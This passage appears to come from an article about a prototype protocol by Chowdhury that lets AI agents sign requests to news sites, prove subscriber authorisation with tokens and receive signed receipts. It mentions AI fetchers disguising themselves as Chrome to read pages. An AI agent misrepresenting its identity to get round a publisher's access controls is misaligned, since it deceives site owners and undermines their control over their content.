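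An agent signs its request, including its purpose, with Web Bot Auth. The newspaper's server checks the signature and the terms, then delivers the page with a signed receipt, requests payment, or refuses. Chowdhury's prototype is about 600 lines of code and adds 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds to a request.

Request signing doesn't stop a disguised fetcher from reading pages that are open to anyone. A site's owner can require signatures for part of the site, but that would block every human reader along with software posing as Chrome, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests. A newspaper with free articles has to let unsigned visitors in, and Chowdhury admits that the protocol can't force anyone to sign.

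It does give agents a stronger incentive to identify themselves honestly than a place on Cloudflare's list does, because a declared agent can reach pages that a disguised one can't. Someone who subscribes to the newspaper could authorise an assistant to read subscriber articles, and the assistant would prove its authorisation with a token that doesn't reveal the subscriber's name to the newspaper. The token works only for the company that received it, so a scraper that stole it couldn't use it. An assistant that posed as Chrome would get only the free articles.

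The design would work only if publishers and AI companies both adopted it, and so far Chowdhury has tested it on a single machine with no real visitors. Chowdhury suggests that a large publisher could test within a year of deployment whether it changes how AI companies behave.
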